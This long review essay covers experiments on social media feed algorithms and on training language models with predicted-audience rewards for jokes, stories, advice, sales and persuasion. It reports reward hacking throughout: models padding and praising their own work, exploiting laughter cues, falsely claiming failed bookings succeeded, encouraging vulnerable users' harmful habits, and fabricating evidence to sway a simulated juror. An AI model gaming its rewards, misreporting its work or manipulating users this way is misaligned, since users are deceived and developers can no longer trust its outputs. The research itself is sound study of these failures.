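Researchers have to assign feeds at random to find out whether feeds change people. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

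Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. For people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so personality differences may explain part of the asymmetry.

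This result helps to explain why researchers working with Meta found no detectable effect on political attitudes when they replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. If an algorithm's influence persists in the accounts people follow, turning the algorithm off is a poor way to measure the effect it has already had.

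Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how a browser extension can intercept posts and put them in a different order. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method with 1,256 users of X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). For a week, they showed some users fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and others more. Compared with users whose feeds stayed the same, the first group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and the second group felt 2.5 degrees colder.

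Neither change had a significant effect on engagement. People engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but the hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts. If that holds generally, an engagement target rewards a recommender for showing political posts, but not for choosing hostile ones over other political posts. The estimates were imprecise, so a larger experiment might find a small difference.

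The largest of these experiments lasted six months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as civil discussion, credible news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. People with the alternative feeds spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences.

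The changes were small, and the researchers could alter only what people saw on desktop computers. But the experiments consistently show that the posts in a feed can change what people think. They don't show why a platform's algorithm selects the posts that have this effect. X's algorithm may have promoted activists' posts only because users clicked on them, with the change in users' opinions as a side effect.

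### Creators who write for the ranking

A recommender can't make new posts, but the people who make them can see which ones spread. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds, using more than 268,000 posts from each. Posts from entertainment accounts were 21.5% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists were 27.4% more likely, while posts from news organisations were 58.1% less likely. An account that wants a bigger audience therefore has a reason to sound more like an activist or an entertainer and less like a news organisation.

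Those figures measure the reward for adapting, not how many creators adapted. The Kindle Unlimited publishers who padded their books more clearly changed the work itself to suit a measure, although they were responding to a payment rule rather than a ranking.

Feed experiments are harder to interpret because creators adapt to the algorithm. If people already write angrier tweets because angry tweets spread, a chronological feed will contain those tweets too. Milli and colleagues point out that comparing it with the algorithmic feed may then understate the algorithm's long-term effect. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users also gives creators no reason to change what they write. Stray and colleagues expect that their alternatives would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because creators would respond.

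This narrows the difference between selecting works and making them. A recommender that rewards a certain kind of post may eventually have many more such posts to choose from, even though it can't write one.

### Does a recommender change users to raise its score?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that recommender systems already change people because doing so raises the systems' scores. Algorithms that maximise clicks, he writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable". The reasoning is that a recommender can get more clicks from people whose clicks it can predict. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm may get more clicks by making users more extreme.

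In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences but doubted that current ones did. Making a person more predictable is difficult, and he expected any gain to be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click on. He also distinguished changing preferences from providing information. If a recommender introduces someone to a new channel and they watch twenty more of its videos, they may have liked that kind of video all along.

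Direct field evidence for Russell's claim is scarce. In the article quoted above, he supports it with an essay he co-wrote for the magazine *Wired*. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, acknowledged in a 2022 paper that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". The later experiments on X don't supply direct evidence either. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm changed opinions but had no significant effect on partisanship or on hostility between parties, and they did not test whether users became more predictable.

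In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) break the process into three links. What people engage with affects what the recommender shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. They found some evidence for each link, though the effects were often small or depended on the context. Studies measured the links too differently for anyone to connect the links together, and only simulations had covered the whole loop.

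Even a complete loop would not prove Russell's claim. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click could show extreme videos because people click on them, gradually make its users more extreme, and then show them more of those videos. One reply to Freitas-Groff suggested imagining that extreme videos had no effect on how predictable people were. If training would still have produced the same recommender, making people predictable was not the reason it showed the videos. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the same comparison in their definition, which says that a recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's preferences.

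It may make no difference to users which process changed them, but the distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Removing the reward for later engagement should help if a recommender is changing people to increase that engagement. It would do little about a feedback loop driven by the next click.

### Data that would decide the question

Stray and colleagues describe how to test the loop on a video platform, using the same measure of extremity throughout. A browser extension could engage with extreme videos in the background to see whether the recommender then shows more of them. Researchers could add extreme videos to some people's feeds and survey their opinions. A third experiment would test whether a change in opinion affects what people choose to watch. This is harder to test because deliberately making people more extreme would be unethical.

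To test Russell's claim, a platform would also have to vary the recommender's training. It could train two recommenders on the same data, rewarding one for users' later engagement and the other only for the next click, and assign users to them at random. After several months, everyone would see the same set of new items. If the claim is right, people who had used the recommender rewarded for later engagement should respond to those items more predictably. The platform should also find in its logs that this recommender gave up clicks early on to produce the change, as the simulated one did when it showed partisans articles they disliked.

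A longer horizon can also discourage clickbait or encourage a recommender to explore what a user likes, so the platform would need to check whether the extra engagement came from users whose tastes had changed or from users who had found better channels. Asking users to rate unfamiliar items by unfamiliar creators, before and after, would help to distinguish the two.

With a simple comparison, the experiment would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, the size that the six-month experiment found for polarisation. That is a lot for university researchers to recruit but very few for a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

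Platforms also control most of the information that such a test requires. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* had to base its account of how these systems work on published research, documents leaked from Facebook and what it calls companies' minimal public documentation. An outside researcher can use a browser extension to change what a person sees, but can't find out which later clicks the recommender got credit for in training.

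## Training models on a predicted audience: humour and fiction

Researchers who train a language model to write jokes or stories can choose the reward and read everything the model writes. This lets them check more directly than outsiders studying a platform whether training raises the score without improving the work.

People are too slow to supply the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model that wrote 512 stories at each of 200 steps. At five minutes per story, one person would need more than 8,500 hours to read them all.

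A developer can instead use an audience model, a language model that continues the text as a listener would, and read off the probability it gives to laughter. The other option is a reward model, which gives each work a score, r. Developers usually train it on pairs of works so that the probability of a person preferring work A to work B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two works have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the favourite. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring work's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

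### One round of training

Suppose a model is learning to be funny in conversation, and a colleague complains that the supply cupboard contains eleven staplers and no staples. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes eight replies.
2. The audience model reads each reply and estimates how likely the colleague is to laugh, which gives the reply a score.
3. The training program subtracts the average score of the eight. If the average is 0.20, a reply that scored 0.35 gets +0.15 and one that scored 0.10 gets −0.10.
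4. The program adjusts the model to make replies with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

Then it moves on to another conversation. Researchers call this method group relative policy optimisation, and most of the experiments below use it or a close variant.

These steps don't record why a reply scored well. If three of the eight replies end in "Haha!" and the audience model predicts more laughter after them, training will make "Haha!" more common. But if none of the eight ends that way, training can't reinforce that ending, so the model may not learn to exploit this weakness in the reward.

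### A reward for the next laugh

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tried to make a model good-humoured in ordinary conversation. The model worked through office tasks with another language model, which sometimes teased it, joked or complained. Its only instruction was to reply naturally, in one or two sentences. After each reply, an audience model continued the conversation as the partner, and the reward rose with the probability that this continuation began with laughter. The reward also favoured staying on topic and penalised repetition and unwanted formatting.

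Larson measured the probability of laughter in nats, a logarithmic unit. Adding one nat multiplies a probability by e, or about 2.72. The humour part of the reward, which Larson calls taste, converts this measurement to a scale from 0, for a probability of one in 100 million or less, to 1, when laughter is certain. One nat equals about 0.054 on that scale.

To test the reward, Larson added "Haha!" to the model's replies in 500 saved conversations. This raised the log-probability of laughter by 6.36 nats on average, which made laughter about 580 times as probable (a geometric mean). The probability rose in 88% of the conversations. A laughing emoji had a slightly smaller effect, of 5.75 nats.

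In one evaluation, the probability typically started at about one in 1.6 million, so even a 580-fold increase left it below one in 2,500. But the reward depends on the logarithm of the probability, so a two-syllable laugh raised the reward by about a third of the whole taste scale.

The partner's laughter also raised the model's score. Larson compared scores for 1,000 replies with and without the partner's laughter in the transcript. Laughter just before the reply added 0.10 to taste, enough to make another laugh six or seven times as likely. This is probably because the audience model was continuing a transcript, and people who have just laughed often laugh again, regardless of the latest reply. In the training data, the partner's laughter predicted differences in taste between conversations better than anything else Larson measured. Features of the model's own replies explained only about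 1% of those differences.

The partner may have laughed because an earlier reply was funny, but the reward still credits the laugh to the later one.

Larson also considered rewarding surprise directly, using a test in which a model predicts an ordinary reply and then one with a twist. The actual reply passes if it differs enough from the ordinary prediction and is closer to the one with the twist. The test measures closeness by comparing the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to capture meaning. Twelve of 50 witty replies passed, as did 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled into nonsense.

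A second check measured how plausible each text was as language, and it separated the shuffled replies from the real ones perfectly. But when Larson combined the two checks, they also rejected some witty replies and failed wider tests, so neither became part of the reward. Witty replies are often unlikely as language too, which makes it hard to screen out nonsense without also rejecting jokes.

### Deleting laughter before the audience model reads it

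Larson dealt with the laughter cues by deleting laughter from the copy of the conversation that the audience model reads, while leaving the real replies unchanged. The first version deleted only the model's own laughter, but the partner's laughter also raised the score, so the final version deleted everyone's.

Larson tried the final version on fourteen endings that suggest laughter. Nine of them, including "lol", "hahaha" and "heh", had each added between 5.3 and 7.5 nats before the fix and added almost nothing after it. But the fix missed three emoji and the emoticon "xD", which still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats. The ending "(laughs)" still added about 2 nats, down from 7.

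A developer can add the missing symbols to the list, but some cues are harder to delete. Before the fix, ending a reply with "Nice!" raised the log-probability of laughter by 1.19 nats, which more than triples the probability. Friendly words are a normal part of friendly conversation, so deleting them all would remove much of what the audience model is supposed to judge.

### What the humour training achieved

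Larson trained the model in three successive runs, and only the last used the corrected scoring. Across 1,000 matched conversations, the combined score rose by 0.0903, from 0.6516 for the original model to 0.7419 for the final one. Taste rose by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. Two repeats of the evaluation with new conversations gave gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086.

Roughly two-thirds of the combined gain came from a fall in the number of conversations scoring zero, from 184 to 110. A conversation scores zero if the model breaks a formatting rule even once, or if none of its replies stays on topic, so most of the gain had little to do with humour. By Larson's formula, taste accounts for less than a twentieth of it. Taste rose by about 0.17 nats, almost the same as the 0.16 that ending a reply with "Hmm." added before the fix.

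In the second run, Larson made taste the largest part of the reward, but the taste score rose by only 0.0032, too little to distinguish from chance. When Larson rescored the same conversations with the laughter deleted, the gain shrank to 0.0001.

The partner's laughter arose in the conversations, but Larson added "Haha!" and the other endings by hand, and did not see the trained model exploit them. The four endings that the fix missed were very rare in about 150,000 of the models' replies. The most common appeared at most 15 times in 16,000 replies, with no sign of strategic use. Yet by the taste formula, ending one reply in ten with one of these symbols would have raised taste by at least 0.024, well above the target. Perhaps the symbols appeared too rarely for training to pick up their effect, or 200 steps were too few.

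The study shows that the measure could be influenced, but not that a model learns to influence it during training. Larson also had no human evaluation of the final model, so people may not find it any funnier despite the small rise in taste.

Training on a different predicted audience might have changed the model differently. Larson trained a second scorer on ratings from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, and it learned to rank captions from contests outside its training data. But on conversational replies, its rankings tended to be the reverse of the audience model's. When Larson reviewed the disagreements, the audience model did better, but the judgments of one reviewer, who sometimes found neither reply funny, can't establish which scorer better matches a wider audience.

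### Jokes written for one judge

Training exposed a judge's weaknesses in an informal 2025 experiment, *Generating the funniest joke with RL (according to GPT-4.1)*. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote jokes, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored them. At first GPT-4.1 only rated how funny each joke was, from 1 to 5, and the small model kept repeating classic jokes. The experimenters then gave GPT-4.1 more detailed criteria, including originality. The scores climbed, and the jokes became absurd. The small model also learned to add "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 scored highly, though the experimenters disagreed with those scores.

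Such judges' scores can depend heavily on how the request is worded. One reader gave the winning joke to another model, Claude, which rated it 6 out of 10. When the reader asked again, saying that some of the jokes would be good and some bad and requesting completely honest ratings, Claude gave the joke a 3.

These results are a few people's opinions of a few jokes. GPT-4.1 also rated the jokes directly, whereas Larson's audience model predicted a listener's next words. But the experiment shows a model drifting towards one judge's taste without being told to be absurd.

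### Stories that grew longer

Shortcuts also appeared in larger experiments with stories and other creative writing. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained the same starting model in two ways. One version learned from an ordinary reward model that gives each text a single score. The other, called Writing-Zero, learned from a reward model that compares two texts and explains its choice.

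With the single score, responses averaged 1,872 in length, compared with 1,292 for Writing-Zero. (Jia and colleagues do not state the unit.) The responses also contained an average of 417 units of added explanation, in which the model justified or praised its own work, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero. If the explanations count towards the length, they make up about 60% of the difference. Jia and colleagues note that models trained in this way often explain at length how well a text meets the user's requirements, even when it doesn't.

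Some of the single-score version's responses became gibberish early in training. Even so, it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, the highest score in the comparison. On the team's own test it scored 2.83, against 3.84 for Writing-Zero. A second automated judge may therefore fail to detect the problem, because shortcuts that raise scores from one judge can also raise scores from another. The team's own test also relied on a reward model, though that model's scores agreed closely with human judgements.

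Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw a similar growth in length in *RLMR*. When they trained a model only on a reward for good writing, it earned a higher reward than any other version they tried, but its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. It also became worse at following instructions, and its success rate on a test of checkable instructions, such as word limits, fell from 83.4% to 80.4%. They give the example of a request for a slogan of no more than 15 words, where a slogan that breaks the limit scores 9.0 and one that respects it scores 8.9.

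Their remedy lowers the score of any response that breaks a rule until it is below the group's average, so that training always makes that response less likely. Suppose three responses score 19 in total, and the one that broke a rule scored 8. Subtracting 4 from its score leaves it with 4, below the new average of 5. In a human comparison on 200 requests, the model trained this way won 45.5% of the time against the one trained only on good writing, and the rest were ties or losses.

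### Galactic stories and goblins

Baldo and colleagues give the most detailed account of how stories change under such a reward. Their reward model had learned from human preferences between stories, and the scores it gave kept rising throughout training. On a separate creative-writing benchmark graded by another language model, the stories' score rose to 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8.

By the end of training, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model also wrote out its reasoning before each story. The share of these reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored them.

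Baldo and colleagues then tried adding penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 stories along with their scores, looked for flaws that the higher-scoring ones shared, and could add one flaw to a list. Another model checked every new story against the list, and each flaw cost the story half a point. A flaw came off the list once it stopped appearing. Over the run, the list included:

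- characters who exchange contradictory lines that only sound profound
- padding, such as new villains and confrontations that repeat the same point
- repeated epilogues that continue long after the plot has ended
- sceptics who abandon their position after one short speech
- stakes that grow out of all proportion, as when a sheep turns out to be preventing the destruction of a continent.

With the penalties, the stories reached 62.1 on the benchmark and finished at 60.5. Late in training, their average reward-model score was 10.93, compared with 12.19 for the stories written without penalties. The formula given earlier predicts from this gap that people would prefer the story without penalties about 78% of the time, whereas the benchmark ranks the stories written with penalties higher.

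Baldo and colleagues did not ask human readers which was right. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, so it may have favoured stories that avoided the flaws it had picked out. In a parallel experiment on counselling, two other models confirmed that the penalties helped, but the fiction experiment had no such check.

Habits of this kind can also reach the public. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward meant to encourage its playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to give higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own outputs in later training helped the habit spread to responses without that personality.

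OpenAI concedes that one goblin can be charming. Readers tire of goblins only after meeting many, which a reward that scores one response at a time can't detect. The word "galactic" is a similar case. Even Larson's repetition penalty would not have caught either habit across conversations, because it compared each reply only with earlier replies in the same conversation.

### Reward models that give reasons

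A reward model that writes out its reasons might be harder to exploit than one that only produces a number. Writing-Zero's reward model lists criteria suited to the request, criticises both texts, then scores them. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a similar reward model for stories in *Rewarding Creativity*. It agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs, compared with 54.1% for a single-score model, which was little better than guessing.

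Jia and colleagues found the opposite ranking on their own creative-writing pairs. Their reason-giving model predicted people's choices correctly 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for their single-score model, yet training with the reason-giving model gave better results on their test. A reward model's accuracy on existing texts is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training, since training can produce texts unlike those.

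Baldo and colleagues found further evidence of this in their counselling experiment. They retrained their reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs chosen to correct the flaws they had found. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they used it to train a new counsellor, the reward again rose while the benchmark score fell, and most of the flaws were new.

Human readers have confirmed some of the gains from reason-giving reward models. Li and colleagues asked people to compare stories written for 300 prompts. Readers preferred the story from Li and colleagues' system in 66.8% of comparisons with a system trained on the single score, and the other story in 20.9%. When the two systems differed only in the reward model, readers preferred the one that used reasons 62.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the reasons helped, although the single-score model was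 a weak baseline.

The human evidence from Jia and colleagues is weaker. Their evaluators judged 166 responses from Writing-R1, a related model that had learned from examples of good writing before the reward training began. They rated its response better than that of a counterpart trained on the single score 28 times, worse 18 times and about equal 120 times. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The evaluators did not compare Writing-Zero with the version that padded its responses.

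In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added safeguards to a reward model that writes new criteria for each request. Before the reward model compares two stories, the training program removes the writer's planning notes, much as Larson removed laughter, so that an impressive plan can't make a weak story win. A win adds 2 points and a loss subtracts 2, but a text of the wrong length can lose up to 5, so winning can't make up for the penalty when a poem meant to be short is far too long. Wei and colleagues checked this reward model mainly against the choices of other language models, so its agreement with human readers is less certain.

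### Choosing the best of fifty jokes

A developer can also use a predicted audience to choose among finished jokes without training the model that writes them. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, had several language models write 50 jokes for each assignment, such as a joke about a given headline. A preference model then picked the one it predicted people would like most.

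To build the preference model, the researchers asked a language model to describe how pairs of jokes differed and reduced the descriptions to 17 features, such as wordplay or a clear punchline. They then used people's choices between jokes to learn how much each feature mattered. In a competition decided by people voting between pairs of jokes, their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

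These votes are better evidence than any model's score that people liked the jokes, but they don't show how much the selection contributed. The system also used strong language models and a multi-step method for writing the jokes, and the competition did not test it without the preference model.

The preference model often predicted poorly for audiences it wasn't trained on. A version trained on Reddit votes correctly predicted 83% of choices on Reddit, but only 51% and 52% in two other groups, where guessing would get 50%. Versions trained on those two groups did better on Reddit, predicting 61% and 72% of choices there. This fits the earlier finding that amusement depends mostly on how well a joke suits the particular listener.

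Selection is also safer than training in one respect. Picking the best of 50 jokes can exploit a mistake in the preference model only if one of the 50 happens to trigger it. Repeated training reinforces whatever the preference model wrongly rewards, so the writing model produces it more often. A word like "galactic" can spread to almost every story this way.

### Fooling a model and manipulating a person

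Adding "Haha!" to raise an audience model's score wrongs nobody, because the audience model isn't a person whose time can be wasted and the conversations in Larson's experiment had no human participants. The harm comes later, when a model that learned the shortcut gives a user a worse joke or a padded story.

An audience model that stays fixed during training is also harder to change than a real audience. It starts afresh with each conversation, so it can't get used to a catchphrase over many shows. Within a conversation, though, earlier laughter changes how it responds to later replies, so a system rewarded for the whole conversation may gain by getting laughter into the transcript early. That effect ends with the conversation, unless the developers later update the audience model on what the system wrote.

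Whether a shortcut would also work on people depends on why it works on the model. The audience model's predictions about people may be wrong, as the surprise test was when it passed shuffled words. But the model learned from human writing, so it may correctly predict that people often laugh after someone else does. Larson did not test whether the cues would amuse people. In the experiments described earlier, other people's laughter raised listeners' ratings of jokes, but the laughter didn't come from the person telling the joke.

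The last column of the table below is a judgement, because none of these studies added the shortcut for some readers and removed it for others.

| Shortcut | How it came up | Would it work on people? |
|---|---|---|
| "Haha!" or a laughing emoji | Larson added it | Possibly |
| Shuffled words | Larson added them | No |
| Bonus jokes | Training found them | Perhaps, if they are good |
| Padding and repeated epilogues | Training found them | Perhaps on a rater who skims |
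| Praise for its own work | Training found it | On a reader who doesn't check |
| "Galactic" and goblins | Training found them | At first, until readers notice the repetition |

A model comes closest to manipulation when it praises its own work. If it adds a note falsely claiming that its story meets every requirement, the note may mislead a hurried reader as well as a reward model. Reward models learn from human choices, so they may pick up some human weaknesses. Training on real people's feedback can also teach models to deceive, as the next section describes.

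A more accurate audience model would correct only some of these shortcuts. It would stop rewarding nonsense that amuses nobody, but if people do laugh more after "Haha!", it should predict that too. Developers could find out which kind of shortcut they have by testing the work on people with and without the cue, as described earlier for live comedy. If the ratings are the same, the model is wrong. If the cue raises the ratings, the model may be accurate, and the developers still have to decide whether the extra laughs should count.

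## Training models for approval, engagement and belief change

Researchers can't easily prove that a joke or story earned its score unfairly, because people can reasonably disagree about how good it is. Sales pitches, advice and legal arguments are easier to check, since a researcher can compare them with a product description, a booking system or a list of evidence. Several teams have used such tasks to study what a model learns when its reward depends on an audience's reaction. In most of their experiments, another language model plays the audience.

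### Advice that earns a thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose makers had already trained it to avoid harmful replies. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and another model rated its replies as those users would. The training program then made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely. There were four settings:

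- **Therapy.** A user describes a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking or theft, and wants to continue. These users rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** A user asks for a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
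- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling. Users who tried it had a good time and tended to rate the model's next reply more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk.
- **Politics.** A user's question reveals their political views. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

Before training, the model behaved well, except that it was already rather agreeable about politics and sometimes gave poor advice about risks. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Since the models changed only through training on the ratings, this is good evidence that the ratings caused the behaviour.

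The four settings differ in how much the model influences its judge. In therapy, the user rates a single reply, so the model only has to learn what the user already wants to hear. In booking, the model gives the user a false belief. The advice setting most resembles the comedy system that drills a catchphrase, because the first reply changes what the user does, which raises the rating of the second reply. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten replies, but training became too unstable to produce much more harm, so their results don't show whether a model would learn to change someone's tastes slowly.

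### Targeting two users in a hundred

Few real users would give a chatbot positive feedback for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a majority of users who preferred sound advice and a vulnerable minority who rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like a chatbot's memory of earlier chats. The notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

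A model scores highest when it reads the notes and treats the two groups of users differently. Suppose 98 of 100 users like sound advice and the other 2 like encouragement, and each gives one point for a reply they like and nothing for one they don't. Sound advice for everyone earns 98 points, encouragement for everyone earns 2, and giving each group the reply it likes earns all 100.

The result held even when the notes no longer described users as "gullible". The model only needs some sign of which group a user belongs to, and a service that keeps its users' histories has many such signs. If such a service trained a comedy system on star ratings, the system might learn which users give five stars when it begs for them, and beg only those users.

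Standard tests can miss this kind of targeting. The researchers tested their trained models on two benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them, and one for toxic language. The scores often barely changed, and for the model trained with 2% vulnerable users they matched the original model's. This is probably because the benchmark questions lack the signs that trigger the behaviour.

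The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had never rewarded its written reasoning. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply. The targeting alone doesn't show whether the model intends to manipulate anyone, because a learned habit of encouraging users who are described in certain ways would produce the same replies as a plan.

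### Filtering and safety training

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from two public safety datasets into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the models' benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

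The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it classified as harmful from the training data. The researchers tried giving the filter a list of principles, having it score harm from 1 to 5, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced the harm, but none worked best in every setting.

In therapy and politics, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In booking, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model was still rewarded for avoiding complaints. It learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

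### Sales pitches, campaign statements and posts

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compete for an audience by writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience, 20 people with different personas who each read two messages, commented on them and chose one. One training method trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. A second, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and other harms.

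The paper's abstract sometimes pairs a gain from one model or method with a harm from another, such as Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in election disinformation. The table pairs gains and harms from the same model, trained with text feedback. The win rate is the trained model's share of wins against its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate | False or misleading before | After |
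|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Qwen's social media posts gained most, winning 57.5% of their contests, but their rate of disinformation nearly tripled, even though the models had been instructed to be truthful. One post said that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. Llama's posts also became more popular, but fewer of them were false.

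Each percentage is based on 1,024 messages, so some of the changes amount to only a few messages. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 and Llama's from about 23 to 27, while Qwen's false posts rose from 17 to 49. If we treat the messages as independent, only the rise in Qwen's false posts is clearly too large to be chance. The fall in Llama's false posts, from about 80 to 57, is borderline. El and Zou had GPT-4o grade everything three times, but the spread of those grades measures only the grader's consistency, not how much the results would vary with new messages or another round of training.

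The increase in false claims was also too small to explain most of the extra wins. The share of false posts from Qwen rose by 3.1 percentage points, so even if every additional false post had turned a loss into a win, they would account for less than half of the 7.5-point gain. For Llama's sales pitches, the gain was 5.9 points, while the share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3. The models must mostly have learned something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for the grader to flag.

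False details may be partly a by-product of that livelier style, because a model that learns to be specific may invent details when it has none. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training with text feedback, the model praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone", which was not in the product description.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. The share of Qwen's posts that were false again increased with text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%. With both audiences, populist language in campaign statements increased in every comparison, though people may disagree about whether that is a harm. But with the second audience, election disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour did not increase on average. Training on the audience's choices therefore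 probably caused the rise in Qwen's false posts, but there is much weaker evidence that competing for an audience generally makes models dishonest.

They also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated audience's rate was almost the same, at 55.9%, so the writing that pleased simulated customers also pleased real ones. This result doesn't show that people fell for false claims, because few of the pitches contained any.

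### A prosecutor and a stubborn juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that built *UniCreative*) rewarded a model almost entirely for changing a listener's belief. The model played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and received a fixed list of evidence for each. Another model played a juror, who saw only the prosecutor's speeches and gave a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The researchers counted any specific fact as fabricated if it appeared in neither the evidence nor the case background.

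A stubborn juror began by putting the probability of guilt at 0.10, so the largest possible rise was 0.90. After 100 training steps, the average rise went from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also used more coercive language, such as telling the juror what to believe. They made more false claims in two settings they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

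The stubborn juror made fabrication more common. By the end of training, the smaller model used false information in nearly every trial with that juror, compared with 73% of trials with a juror who began at 50%. A demanding judge doesn't necessarily make a system more honest, because if honest arguments earn less reward from that judge, the system has more to gain from other methods.

These results are the clearest in this group of experiments because training on belief change had a large effect in both models, and the effect held for cases outside the training set. But the set-up also favoured lying. The prosecutor was asked to be honest, but the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The juror also could not check claims and heard no defence. The experiment therefore shows what models learn from this reward when the listener has to trust the speaker, as users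 did when the booking assistant hid an error from them.

### Honest and dishonest arguments both raise belief

To see which methods the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues looked for 42 persuasion strategies in 8,800 trials and measured how strongly each was associated with the juror's final belief. They first removed the average differences between cases, models and prompts, because some cases are easier to win and some models and prompts are more persuasive.

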